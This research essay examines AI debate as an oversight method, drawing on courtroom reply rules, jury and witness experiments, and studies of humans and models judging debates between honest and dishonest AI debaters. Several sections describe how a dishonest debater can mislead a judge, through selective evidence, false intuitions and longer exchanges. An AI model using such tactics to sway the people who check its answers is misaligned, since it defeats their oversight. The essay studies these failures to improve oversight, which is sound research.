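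A designer could write such a rule into the judge's instructions, but Glazer and Rubinstein's table requires a known list of independent, equally important issues, which few real questions have. It is more practical to have Alice commit to the claims her answer depends on and let Bob refute any one of them. The judge then doesn't have to interpret silence, but must know which claims the answer needs and recognise a successful refutation.

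## Courts: how they ration reply, and what experiments on trials found

Judges and jurors often miss what an advocate's silence implies, and lawyers nearly always have more to say. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States, England and Canada let the two sides do most of the talking but restrict who may answer whom, and about what. In a typical criminal trial, the prosecution calls its witnesses and the defence cross-examines them, then they swap roles. The prosecution can sometimes bring further evidence in rebuttal. Finally, both sides sum up for the jury.

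### Who speaks last

The order of the closing speeches differs from country to country:

| | Closing speeches |
|---|---|
| US federal courts | Prosecution, defence, prosecution again |
| England and Wales since 1964 | Prosecution, defence |
| Canada, if the defence has called evidence | Defence, prosecution |

The American order has been in force since 1975. According to the drafting committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (2015), justice is best served if defendants know the prosecution's actual arguments before deciding whether to reply and what to say. Prosecutors could defeat this purpose by saving their arguments for the second speech. In a case summarised in Justia's *United States v. Smith* (2020), an appeals court held that prosecutors can't skip the first speech and still give the second, though it let the conviction stand. Tennessee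 Courts' *Rule 29.1* is stricter and requires the state's first speech to cover its whole theory of the case.

The usual reasons for giving prosecutors a second speech have little to do with finding the truth. In *Suggest Change to Fed. R. Civ. P. 29.1*, Kerzetski (2020) asked the federal rules committee to abolish the second speech and attached a 2000 article by the law professor John Mitchell that reviews these reasons. The last word is meant to compensate prosecutors for having to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Some lawyers add that a convicted defendant can appeal if the prosecutor abuses the last word, whereas prosecutors have no remedy if the defence abuses it. Mitchell rejects the burden-of-proof argument because American criminal procedure deliberately favours the defendant "even at the expense of truth". A system designed to free ten guilty people rather than convict one innocent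 person treats wrongful convictions as worse than wrongful acquittals, whereas judge accuracy counts both errors equally.

In English trials, the prosecution once spoke last if the defence called anyone besides the accused to testify about the facts. In a House of Lords debate published by UK Parliament (1964), Viscount Colville said this forced defence lawyers to choose between useful evidence and the final word. Some people had argued for keeping the old order because an impartial summary from the prosecution would help jurors more than a one-sided appeal from the defence. But Lord Chorley had often heard prosecutors end a trial with "quite a fighting speech", which he thought was bound to affect jurors even after a careful summing-up by the judge. The *Criminal Procedure (Right Of Reply) Act 1964* (1964) moved the prosecution's reply to before the defence's closing speech. Colville's main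 evidence that this was safe was that Scotland already used the same order without harm.

Canada kept a version of the old English dilemma, and in 1998 its highest court had to decide whether that was fair. Jeffrey Rose had been tried for strangling his mother. He said that she had killed herself and that he had panicked and disposed of the body. Martin's *Interrogating the prosecution process* describes the case as close, with the pathologists on both sides agreeing that the death could as easily have been suicide as homicide. The defence's pathologist told the prosecutor in court that the victim's face would have stayed blue until somebody removed the cord, and that a reasonably skilled observer would have noticed. Nobody had asked Rose about this. Because the defence had called evidence, it had to address the jury first, and it didn't mention the colour. The prosecutor then suggested to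 the jury that Rose hadn't described a blue face because there hadn't been one. The judge refused to let the defence reply, and the jury convicted Rose of murder.

In *R. v. Rose (J.)* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the defence already knew the evidence and that the prosecutor's questions should have alerted it to the prosecution's argument. Trial judges could still allow a reply in the clearest cases of unfairness, such as when the prosecution had misled the defence about its theory. Justice Binnie, dissenting, wrote that skilful lawyers can create very different impressions from the same facts, so a party may need to answer the "spin" as much as the facts.

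The same disagreement applies to AI debates about a story that both debaters have read. On the majority's view, a rebuttal adds little because a good opening can anticipate everything the other side might say. But a 150-word opening can't deal with every misleading use an opponent might make of every sentence. A rebuttal lets the honest debater devote those words to the one misleading use the opponent has chosen.

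### How much a closing speech changes

The majority in *Rose* also cited psychological research to show that speaking last gives no particular advantage. Martin objects that this research consisted of three studies from the 1960s and one from 1978, which compared how persuasive first and last speeches were. None tested Rose's situation, in which one side made a new point and the other had no chance to answer it.

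Surveys of jurors are a rough guide to how much closing arguments matter. Mitchell describes research by the sociologist Bettyruth Walter, who watched the closing arguments in 66 trials and interviewed 34 lawyers and 223 jurors. All of the lawyers and 88% of the jurors thought closing arguments were important. But in two other studies, jurors ranked the parts of a trial, and only 4% and 6% put closing arguments first.

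Jurors also reported whether a speech had changed their opinion:

| | Prosecution's speech changed their opinion | Defence's speech changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Walter's jurors | 14% | 10% |
| The other two studies | 5% | 7% |

Mitchell adds the two columns together and concludes that closing arguments could change the minds of one to three jurors on a jury of twelve, which could be decisive where a verdict has to be unanimous. However, people are bad at reporting how they reasoned, and these jurors had just heard a judge tell them that lawyers' arguments aren't evidence. The surveys also don't separate the effect of the prosecutor's rebuttal from that of the first speech, and nobody knows how many of the changes were for the better.

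### New points only

Courts limit what a reply may contain as well as who may make it. In Canada, prosecutors can't "split" their case by holding back evidence until the defence has finished. They may call rebuttal evidence only if the defence has raised something new that they couldn't reasonably have anticipated, according to the Supreme Court of Yukon's summary of the rule. Judges sometimes let the defence answer the rebuttal, after considering how much of it was new and whether the defence had an earlier chance to address the point. Neither side may prolong a trial by disproving details that don't affect the result.

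The same principle applies to closing arguments. In an American drug case reported by FindLaw, the trial judge let the defence speak again after finding that the government had introduced a new theory in its rebuttal.

In appeals, lawyers make most of their case in writing. Under Rule 28 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, reprinted by CustomsMobile, the party that appeals files a brief, the other side answers, and the first party may reply. Any further brief needs the court's permission. Nevada's version, published by Nevada Courts, limits the reply to answering new matter in the opposing brief. Federal judges have similarly objected to appellants who hold back an argument until the other side has filed its only brief. If both sides appeal, each has the other's complaint to answer, so the rule published by the Second Circuit allows four briefs instead of three.

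When cross-examining a witness, federal lawyers should keep to the subjects the witness has already testified about and the witness's credibility, according to Indiana University's *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence*. Texas lawyers can ask about any relevant matter, under *Rule 611 Texas Rules of Evidence*. In both systems, judges must control the questioning to help find the truth, save time and protect witnesses from harassment. A separate rule of completeness deals with misleading extracts from documents.

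Restricting replies to new points also helps courts decide when to end the exchange. If each speech may answer only what was new in the one before it, there is less to answer each time. A lawyer who wants another turn has to identify a point that nobody has had a chance to address.

A rule against new arguments or quotations in the final speech would be useful in AI debates, where a debater may otherwise gain by saving the best argument for the last turn. It would also make experiments easier to interpret, because any improvement the speech made to the judge's verdicts would have to come from its answers to old arguments. Somebody would have to enforce the rule, though, and a judge who doesn't understand the subject may not recognise a new argument.

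### Judges who ask the questions

In much of continental Europe, the judge traditionally does most of the questioning of witnesses. Damaska's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) describes how such trials typically work. The witness first tells the story without much interruption, then the judge asks questions, including some that test the witness's credibility. The prosecution and defence can ask about anything the judge has missed, but by then only "a few informational crumbs" are left. Lawyers don't prepare witnesses, because coaching a witness comes close to a crime. The two sides still make closing arguments, and the defence has the last word.

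Continental lawyers have shown little interest in taking over the questioning of witnesses from the judge. German law has allowed cross-examination since 1877, but Damaska reports that nobody used it in practice. In the 1960s, the chief justice of a Croatian court came back impressed from a visit to America, and the court tried letting the parties question witnesses. The experiment was poorly prepared, and Damaska calls the result a fiasco.

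A judge needs to know something about a case to ask good questions about it. Continental judges learn this from a file that summarises what each witness is likely to say. Anglo-American judges usually have no such file, so they find it hard to ask useful questions even when the rules let them. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' consultancies had the same problem.

But reading the file may make a judge less open-minded. The German criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann reported in 1983 that judges who had read the file before the hearing convicted more often than judges who hadn't. The file contains the results of an investigation that has already pointed to a suspect. In an AI debate, a summary written by one of the debaters would create a similar problem.

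### Wigmore's engine

In his treatise on evidence, first published in 1904, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though he admitted that lawyers often misused it. He relied on the legal profession's experience over about two centuries and had no comparison of verdicts with and without cross-examination.

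Lawyers' experience is a poor guide here because they seldom find out whether they were right. A witness who breaks down under questioning may have been lying, or may have been honest and confused, and the story sounds equally good afterwards either way. Damaska notes that researchers studying real trials face the same obstacle, because they have no independent record of what happened to check the verdict against. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated trials, where the experimenter knows the facts.

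### Partisan lawyers in the laboratory

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began a series of such experiments in the early 1970s. In the first, with Allan Lind, they led some participants to expect that a person in the defendant's position would be guilty. Participants then heard the evidence from either two opposing lawyers or a single neutral one. The expectation had less influence on those who heard opposing lawyers.

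Supporters of the adversary system welcomed this result, but the neutral version wasn't much like a continental trial. Damaska stresses that a continental judge questions the witnesses, whereas these participants only listened. The experiment compared two presenters with one, and it didn't test rebuttal, since both sides could have prepared their presentations in advance.

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) studied how lawyers find and select evidence. In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a fight between two friends. One had knocked the other down and thrown something at him, and the other had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The students decided how much to spend on facts about the case, and then which facts to pass on to the judge. Half represented one of the friends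 and expected to earn more if he won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also controlled what share of the facts favoured each student's side.

| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts bought by partisan students | Facts bought by neutral students |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

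Partisan students searched harder than neutral ones when the facts were against them, but the differences in the other two rows were not statistically significant. Partisan students also passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. On a scale from 0 (a representative selection) to 1 (maximum bias), they averaged about 0.95 against a neutral opponent and 0.85 against a partisan one. The neutral students stayed below 0.15.

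A judge who hears two partisans may therefore think that a one-sided case is closer than it is. When both students were partisan, the one with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average and the one with the stronger case bought 17. If each had passed on only the facts that favoured their own side, the judge would have received about 7 facts for the weaker side and 13 for the stronger, giving the weaker side 35% of the evidence instead of its true share of 25%. In an AI debate, a dishonest debater that searches a long text more thoroughly than its opponent could skew the evidence in the same way, even if every quotation is genuine.

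The small difference between 0.95 and 0.85 means that students disclosed slightly more of the unfavourable evidence when they believed their opponent was partisan, which Lind and colleagues hadn't expected. Perhaps the students thought the other side would reveal it anyway. They worked in separate cubicles and never saw each other's evidence, so this could only be an effect of expecting opposition. The extra effort by students with weak cases also came before anybody had spoken, as it does in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

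Whether opposition brings out a hidden fact seems to depend on what the opponent knows. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) had people play out disputes in which one party had a reason to conceal something. Questioning by the judge worked better than the adversary procedure when the other party knew nothing about the hidden fact, but worse when that party had some idea of what to look for. Debaters who have both read the same story have some idea of what to look for.

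### Lawyers who come to believe their side

Advocates may also lose the ability to judge how strong their own case is. Spamann (2019), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument in class. Within 40 minutes, they predicted a better result for their side than students on the other side did. The bias persisted when Spamann tried to counteract it. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology, suggests that an adversarial role distorts both how lawyers interpret evidence and what they conclude from it.

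The bias can spread from lawyers to witnesses. In an experiment that Sheppard and Vidmar published in 1980, people saw an incident and then spoke to someone playing a lawyer for one of the parties. The witnesses' later testimony tended to favour that party, and it influenced people who heard only the testimony. But less manipulative lawyers often obtained testimony that hurt their own client.

This makes cross-examination less useful to a judge than it might seem. An advocate who sincerely believes a weak argument won't show signs of lying, and asking how confident the advocate feels won't reveal which side is right. An AI debater told to argue for a wrong answer may or may not be affected in a similar way. A saved copy of the AI that was never told to argue for a side would be a better source for an unbiased estimate, and courts have no equivalent.

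### First word or last word

Walker, Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli tested the effect of speaking order in 1972. Actors presented the arguments for the prosecution and the defence, and participants gave more weight to what they heard last, which psychologists call a recency effect. A reply can therefore win verdicts because it comes last, even if it answers none of the other side's arguments.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real trials. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, argued that earlier experiments hadn't reproduced courtroom procedure well enough. When he kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony, the results pointed towards a primacy effect, in which earlier evidence counts for more. Costabile and Klein (2005) found the opposite with incriminating evidence, which led more mock jurors to convict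 when it came from the last witness than from the first. In several later experiments, the last item mattered most when it was strong evidence, such as DNA that clearly pointed to the defendant.

The direction of the order effect may depend on the length of the trial, the strength of the evidence and when people have to give their opinion. A court can't remove the effect, because somebody has to speak last. Experimenters who run AI debates can present the same arguments to different judges in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, and average the results. This cancels any general advantage of speaking last, though the order may still lead an individual judge to the wrong verdict.

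### Witnesses who change correct answers

The most direct evidence against Wigmore comes from experiments on witnesses. In a 2003 study, Zajac and Hayne interviewed five- and six-year-olds about a visit they had made to a police station. After a long delay, an interviewer challenged the children's answers as a cross-examiner might, for example by expressing disbelief. About 85% of the children changed at least one answer, and about a third changed them all. They changed both correct and incorrect answers, and became less accurate overall. In Zajac and Hayne's 2006 follow-up, nine- and ten-year-olds changed fewer answers, but the questioning still made them less accurate.

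Adults can also yield under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011) showed people a film of a theft and had a trainee barrister cross-examine them on it about four weeks later. Roughly three-quarters changed at least one answer, and accuracy fell again.

Defenders of cross-examination can reasonably object that these witnesses had no motive to lie, while the case for cross-examination is largely about people who do. An honest witness whose memory has faded may give in to a confident lawyer, but that isn't evidence of how often a liar would be caught. A real witness would also have a friendly lawyer, who could repair some of the damage with follow-up questions.

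The experiments still matter, because what a judge can learn when a witness changes their story depends on how often honest witnesses do the same. Suppose a judge hears equal numbers of liars and honest witnesses, and cross-examination makes 90% of the liars and 70% of the honest witnesses change their story. A witness who changes their story is then a liar 56% of the time, which is little better than chance. A witness who doesn't is a liar only 25% of the time. A judge who understood these rates would treat standing firm as stronger evidence of honesty than changing a story is of lying.

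| Out of 100 liars and 100 honest witnesses | Change their story | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| Liars | 90 | 10 |
| Honest witnesses | 70 | 30 |

Cross-examination could also deter lying, because some people who expect hostile questions may decide not to lie, or not to testify at all. An experiment with honest witnesses can't detect this benefit, just as the value of Bob's reply in the theory of debate doesn't show up in the verdicts if Alice never risks a lie. But hostile questioning may also deter honest people from testifying, especially if they have seen it go badly for others.

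### Jurors and unsound science

Experiments on expert witnesses come closest to disputes in which the judge doesn't understand the subject. In 1993 the US Supreme Court called vigorous cross-examination and contrary evidence the traditional ways to attack shaky evidence that a judge has let the jury hear. Relying on these assumes that jurors can recognise a flaw once a lawyer or another expert has pointed it out, which is also the central assumption of debate.

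In 1999, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert ran a simulated trial about a hostile workplace. They varied the quality of the research an expert relied on and whether the cross-examiner asked scientifically informed questions about it. The informed questions didn't make mock jurors noticeably better at telling sound research from unsound.

Levett and Kovera (2008) replaced the questions with a rebuttal. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert whose research was either sound or flawed. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either explained what was wrong with the first expert's methods or didn't discuss them.

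Hearing an opposing expert made jurors more likely to convict. It also made them more sceptical of the first expert, regardless of whether the research was good or bad, and a specific criticism of the methods worked no better than a general one. The jurors seem to have learned only that the experts disagreed.

An invented example shows why this kind of scepticism doesn't help. Suppose 50 of 100 experts are right and jurors initially believe them all. If a rebuttal makes jurors reject one expert in five at random, it corrects 10 verdicts and spoils 10. If 80 of the experts were right, it would correct 4 and spoil 16. A rebuttal is informative only if it makes jurors reject wrong experts more often than right ones, and in Levett and Kovera's experiment it didn't.

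This finding is more worrying for AI debate than the experiments on witnesses, because the honest side supplied a relevant criticism and the jurors still couldn't use it. Mock jurors reading a transcript may be less careful than motivated judges, and these jurors couldn't ask either expert to explain. They also had to assess a whole method, whereas a debater can narrow a dispute to one sentence or calculation. But when a dispute can't be narrowed, the judge may treat sound and unsound rebuttals much the same.

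### What a court can't do

Designers of AI debates don't have to copy all of these limits, because some exist only to protect people or save court time. A model can answer far more questions than a witness who has to take time off work, and it can reread the source text instead of relying on a memory from four weeks ago. There is also no obvious reason to give one side the last word to make up for a heavier burden of proof when both answers start out equally likely to be right.

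The saved copies that Barnes and colleagues proposed have a precedent in the Book of Daniel. Two elders accuse Susanna of meeting a lover under a tree. Daniel separates the elders and asks each which tree it was, and they name different ones. Courts sometimes keep witnesses out of the room so they can't match their stories, but can't be sure what the witnesses told each other beforehand. With copies of a model, the full transcript shows exactly what each copy has been given.

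Even so, inconsistent answers don't prove that a debater is lying. A copy of an honest debater might give way to a confident challenge, as the witnesses in the experiments did. Designers can find out how often this happens more easily than courts can, because they can assign correct and incorrect answers to copies of the same model, question them all in the same way and count how many in each group change their story. A judge can learn something from a change if 30% of the honest copies and 80% of the dishonest ones change their story, but almost nothing if the rates are 70% and 75%. Designers would have to measure these rates on questions with known answers, and the rates might differ on harder questions or after further training.

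A court can try a case only once before the same jury, so nobody learns what that jury would have decided without the reply. Designers of AI debates can run the same debate with and without a rebuttal, and check whether the rebuttal helps judges distinguish good arguments from bad ones or only makes them trust both sides less.

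## Debates judged by people

In 2022 researchers, mostly at New York University, had judges decide each question twice, before and after the two sides replied to each other, and found no benefit from the replies. Later experiments found that debate as a whole helps people a good deal, but they changed much else besides the replies, so they don't isolate the replies' effect.

### Two openings and 90 seconds

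In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) began with debates that had no replies. They paid 14 freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and to argue for one of two answers to a question about each. An argument could have up to 500 characters and up to three quotations. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, since a wrong answer is harder to defend.

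The 194 judges came from Mechanical Turk and had 90 seconds per question. They could search the story in that time. Some also saw the writers' quotations, and some saw both the quotations and the arguments. The researchers had picked wrong answers that hurried readers had often chosen, that people who had read the whole story had named as the best decoy, or both. They give judge accuracy for each kind:

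| What the judge saw | Both | Chosen by hurried readers only | Named as best decoy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The quotations helped, but adding the arguments lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points, which the researchers treat as no clear effect. Judges slightly favoured the side that gave them more to read. Ten extra words made them 1.2 points more likely to choose an answer, and an extra quotation made them 4.2 points more likely. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some of them after being misled, but ignoring the arguments made no difference to their accuracy.

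Parrish and colleagues suspected that the lack of replies was part of the problem. The two writers had worked independently, so neither explained what was wrong with the other's argument.

A later experiment with two opening arguments and no replies had a similar result. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions and told them that an AI model was right most of the time. The model was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the people read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall.

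### The same openings with replies

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added replies to the openings from the first study. Newly hired writers each attacked one of the two opening arguments and could add more quotations. The judges were the better-performing half of 32 freelancers from a pilot. They gave one verdict after reading the openings and another after reading the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes and access to the story each time.

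A second verdict might improve simply because the judge has had more time with the story. The researchers could check for this, because on other questions the judges also decided twice but saw only quotations and no arguments. Judges could abstain, and the researchers tried two payment schemes. One made it worth abstaining when less than 60% sure, the other when less than 75% sure. Leaving out the abstentions, the published figures give these accuracies:

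| | First verdict | Second verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60%: quotations only | 81.4% | 81.0% | −0.4 |
| Abstain below 60%: with arguments | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.4 |
| Abstain below 75%: quotations only | 82.2% | 83.0% | +0.8 |
| Abstain below 75%: with arguments | 82.0% | 82.9% | +0.9 |

Accuracy changed by almost the same amount whether or not the judges read replies. Under the stricter scheme, they also abstained less the second time, so the share of all questions they got right rose by 4.1 points with replies and 3.4 points without them, a difference of 0.7 points. Under the milder scheme, the difference was −0.6 points. With only 16 judges, the experiment can't rule out that replies help or hurt by a few points.

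Poorly written counter-arguments don't explain the result. Team members read the debates on four stories and judged that 90% of the honest counter-arguments and 85% of the dishonest ones really answered the opening. On average, they rated the honest ones 7.9 out of 10 and the dishonest ones 7.1.

One debate suggests a better explanation. The question was what an alien ship cared about most, and the wrong answer was that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The honest debater replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a good reply, but a judge with the story on screen could learn the same thing by searching for "bounty". The dishonest debater replied that the honest opening was deceptive because it left out the masters' ill intent, which gave the judge something new to worry about.

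Other questions were about interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Parrish and colleagues noticed that the two sides were more evenly matched on these questions and that both answers could be defended to some extent. If neither side has made a false statement, a reply can't help the judge by exposing one.

The openings also came from writers who had no reason to expect a reply, so this experiment couldn't detect whether the prospect of one makes advocates more careful about what they claim.

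### Student debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, so a judge who doubted a debater's claim had to rely on the other debater to challenge it. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Both debaters wrote their openings at the same time and then answered each other in turn, with up to 750 characters per speech. The judge could comment or ask questions after each round and decided when to stop.

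Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for the consultancies.

On average, judges saw 3.5% of the story in a debate and 5.8% in a consultancy, so more evidence can't explain debate's advantage. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can trust a claim more if an informed opponent could have attacked it and didn't. A consultant has to support the same claim with quotations, and the judge still can't tell what is missing. A right of reply may therefore be useful even when a debater doesn't challenge a claim. But the opponent in a debate also gave an opening argument, which has no equivalent in consultancy, so the 10-point advantage reflects the value of having an opponent, not just the right of reply.

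Comparing debates that ended after one round with longer ones does not reliably show whether extra rounds help, because the judges chose when to stop. They presumably continued when they were unsure. They also lost points for each extra round, so a round was worthwhile only if it helped at least as much as raising their confidence in the correct answer from 80% to 83%. Long debates would therefore tend to be about hard questions, and their judges might be less accurate even if every round helped.

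Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in data that Bowman and colleagues published in 2022, from people who could question a chatbot about factual matters. People who went beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly, probably because those who already knew the answer stopped early, not because further questions misled the others.

The judges' mistakes are more informative. The published percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts among the 154 debates, and a single mistake could have several causes:

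| What went wrong | Debates |
|---|---|
| Honest debater failed to use important evidence | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater | 9 |
| Dishonest debater played on a false intuition | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent | 5 |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 2 |

In 8 of the 24 wrong verdicts, the judge ended the debate before anyone could answer the argument that had decided it. Michael and colleagues propose making judges wait for one more round in such cases. At best, the extra round would have corrected all eight verdicts and raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%, but it might also have overturned some correct verdicts reached after one round.

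The same judges also heard debates between two copies of GPT-4, then a leading model. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 80% when GPT-4 was a consultant. These debates averaged 3.8 rounds, more than the human ones, so GPT-4 had plenty of chances to reply, but it used them badly. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with the opponent's arguments, judges gave GPT-4 1.6 and the human debaters 2.5. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for people. Allowing more turns evidently isn't enough if debaters don't use them to answer their opponents.

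### Judges who could ask and judges who couldn't

Khan and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters a few months later. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, to write 16 versions of each speech. A second model, which hadn't seen the story, picked the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy.

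People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. This figure comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions, so the 28-point gap between it and the accuracy of debate judges is only a rough measure of what the debates added. The gap also includes the effect of the quotations, which in these experiments were the only parts of the story the judges saw.

The experiment did isolate the effect of letting the judge speak. In half of the formats the judge only read a finished transcript, while in the other half the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. Accuracy in debates was the same either way. The researchers found this surprising, because a judge who can speak can direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear. Perhaps the debaters had already covered what most judges would have asked about. Failure to answer the judge contributed to only 5%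 of the wrong verdicts in debates.

This makes it less likely that the judge's questions explain why Michael and colleagues' debates turned out differently from Parrish and colleagues'. The questions could still be the reason, since skilled human debaters may make better use of them than GPT-4-Turbo did.

The judges thought later rounds helped. Of the 16 who answered a survey during the preparatory experiments, none said they usually made up their mind after the first round, and 44% would have found more than three rounds useful. But 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations, so they may have wanted more rounds to see more of the story. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds only with AI judges, so nobody knows how often the human judges would have been correct after one round.

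In their error analysis, the honest debater hadn't answered the opponent in 26% of the debates that were judged wrongly. Since 12% of all debates were judged wrongly, these cases make up about 3% of the total. The share in Michael and colleagues' human debates was almost the same, at 5 out of 154. Always answering the opponent might therefore raise judges' accuracy by up to 3 percentage points, if every one of those answers persuaded the judge.

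Poor choice of quotations was a bigger problem, contributing to 67% of the wrong verdicts, or about 8% of all debates. The honest debater often failed to quote a sentence in the story that proved the honest side right or the dishonest side wrong. A later turn gave debaters a second chance to find that sentence, but they often repeated an earlier quotation instead.

### Ten points from three rounds

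In the debates that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over developments such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, with no story to quote from. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The judges were members of the public who had agreed not to look anything up.

The main result, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 of the study's 507 participants. Two other groups read debates of the same kind and gave their verdicts before going on to discuss the question with others. The published percentages make it possible to count the changed verdicts in all three groups:

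| What followed the debate | People | Before | After | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |

With all three groups combined, the net gain from a whole debate is about 10 points instead of 16. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, since 83 coin tosses would split 58 to 25 or more unevenly less than once in a thousand tries. The first group gained more partly because it started with more wrong verdicts. The debates corrected about a third of the wrong verdicts in every group, while the share of right verdicts they turned wrong varied from 11% to 26%.

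At the combined rates, a debate would help only judges who started out right less than about 69% of the time. Judges who know more may be harder to mislead, so the true limit could be higher. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had also tested debates about COVID-19 and climate change on people with existing beliefs. Carro and colleagues point out that their own participants gained more than Rahman's but started from a lower accuracy.

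Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, even though participants in that group could question the consultant, while those in the debate group could only read. Having an opponent again helped more than being able to ask questions.

Nobody in this study read a debate with fewer than three rounds, but the third group received something like extra rounds. After giving their verdicts, these 105 people joined a chat in which two other AI models argued for the same two statements over three turns, in messages of up to 50 words. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Nine people switched to the correct statement and six switched away from it, a difference that could easily be chance. The participants also took part in the chat, so even this small gain may not come from the models' arguments. Among the 127 people who talked to one another instead, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%.

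### What else changed between the experiments

Parrish and colleagues found no gain from debate, and the later researchers did. The replies are only one of several differences between them:

| | Advocates | Turns per side | What the judge could consult | Could the judge ask questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, openings only | Freelance writers | 1 | The story, for 90 seconds | No |
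| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | Freelance writers | 2 | The story, for 5 minutes per verdict | No |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | 2.7 on average | Quotations only | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Quotations only | In half of the formats |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | Nothing | No |

Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help people who can already look at the story and its key quotations. Without arguments, those people were right 72 to 74% of the time in the first study and 81 to 83% in the second, excluding abstentions. Even readers with unlimited time reach only about 89% on the hard questions in this collection. The later experiments instead compared debate with consultancy, or with judges who knew little or nothing about the question, which left far more room for improvement.

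Hiding the story from the judge probably matters most. The judge then depends on the debaters for both the evidence and the objections to it, so an opponent who can say "the next sentence contradicts that" becomes much more valuable. But the opponent can often supply that sentence in an opening, and none of the three later teams had people judge from the openings alone. Their 10-point gains, over consultancy or over no help, could therefore come mostly from the first round or mostly from the later ones.

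Researchers could find out from existing transcripts, without running new debates. In Khan and colleagues' version without questions, for example, every debate ran for three rounds regardless of what the judge thought. Some new judges could read only the first round and others all three. Any gain from the later rounds would still combine the effects of the replies and the extra quotations. It might also be too large, because a debater who knows two more rounds are coming may save good evidence for later, making the first round weaker than a real one-round debate.

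## Debates judged by AI models

Parrish and colleagues had only 16 people judge debates before and after the replies. AI judges can give thousands of such verdicts cheaply, so most of the evidence on extra turns comes from them. The debaters in these experiments mostly followed written instructions and were not trained to win.

### From one round to six

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic tested debates without replies. In its earlier attempts at debate, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had not been coherent enough for several rounds. In the new test, two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story the judge could not see, and had to guess the other side's objections. An untrained judge model that read both arguments was right on 73.1% of questions, about 6 points more than the 67.2% for one that saw only the question and the two answers.

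In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debates of up to six rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo arguing both sides of 400 questions about stories hidden from the judge. Judge models were most accurate after one or two rounds. With more rounds, the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, got markedly worse, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate as before. The researchers still used three rounds in their other experiments, because a debater needs a second turn to criticise the opponent and a third to answer the opponent's criticism.

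They suggest that the weaker judges couldn't weigh up a long exchange, and that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on. Better quotations from the honest debater might prevent the decline.

Consultancy worked better when it ran longer. A judge model questioned the consultant after each speech, and Khan and colleagues think this made the judge less likely to defer to the consultant. Honest and dishonest consultants both became less persuasive over time, but more doubt can still raise accuracy if the judge was too trusting at first.

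Another of their measurements points the opposite way. GPT-4-Turbo also rated draft speeches for persuasiveness, and its ratings of the honest side rose from round to round while its ratings of the dishonest side fell. Later rounds may have made a strong judge more confident in verdicts it would have got right anyway, without raising its accuracy.

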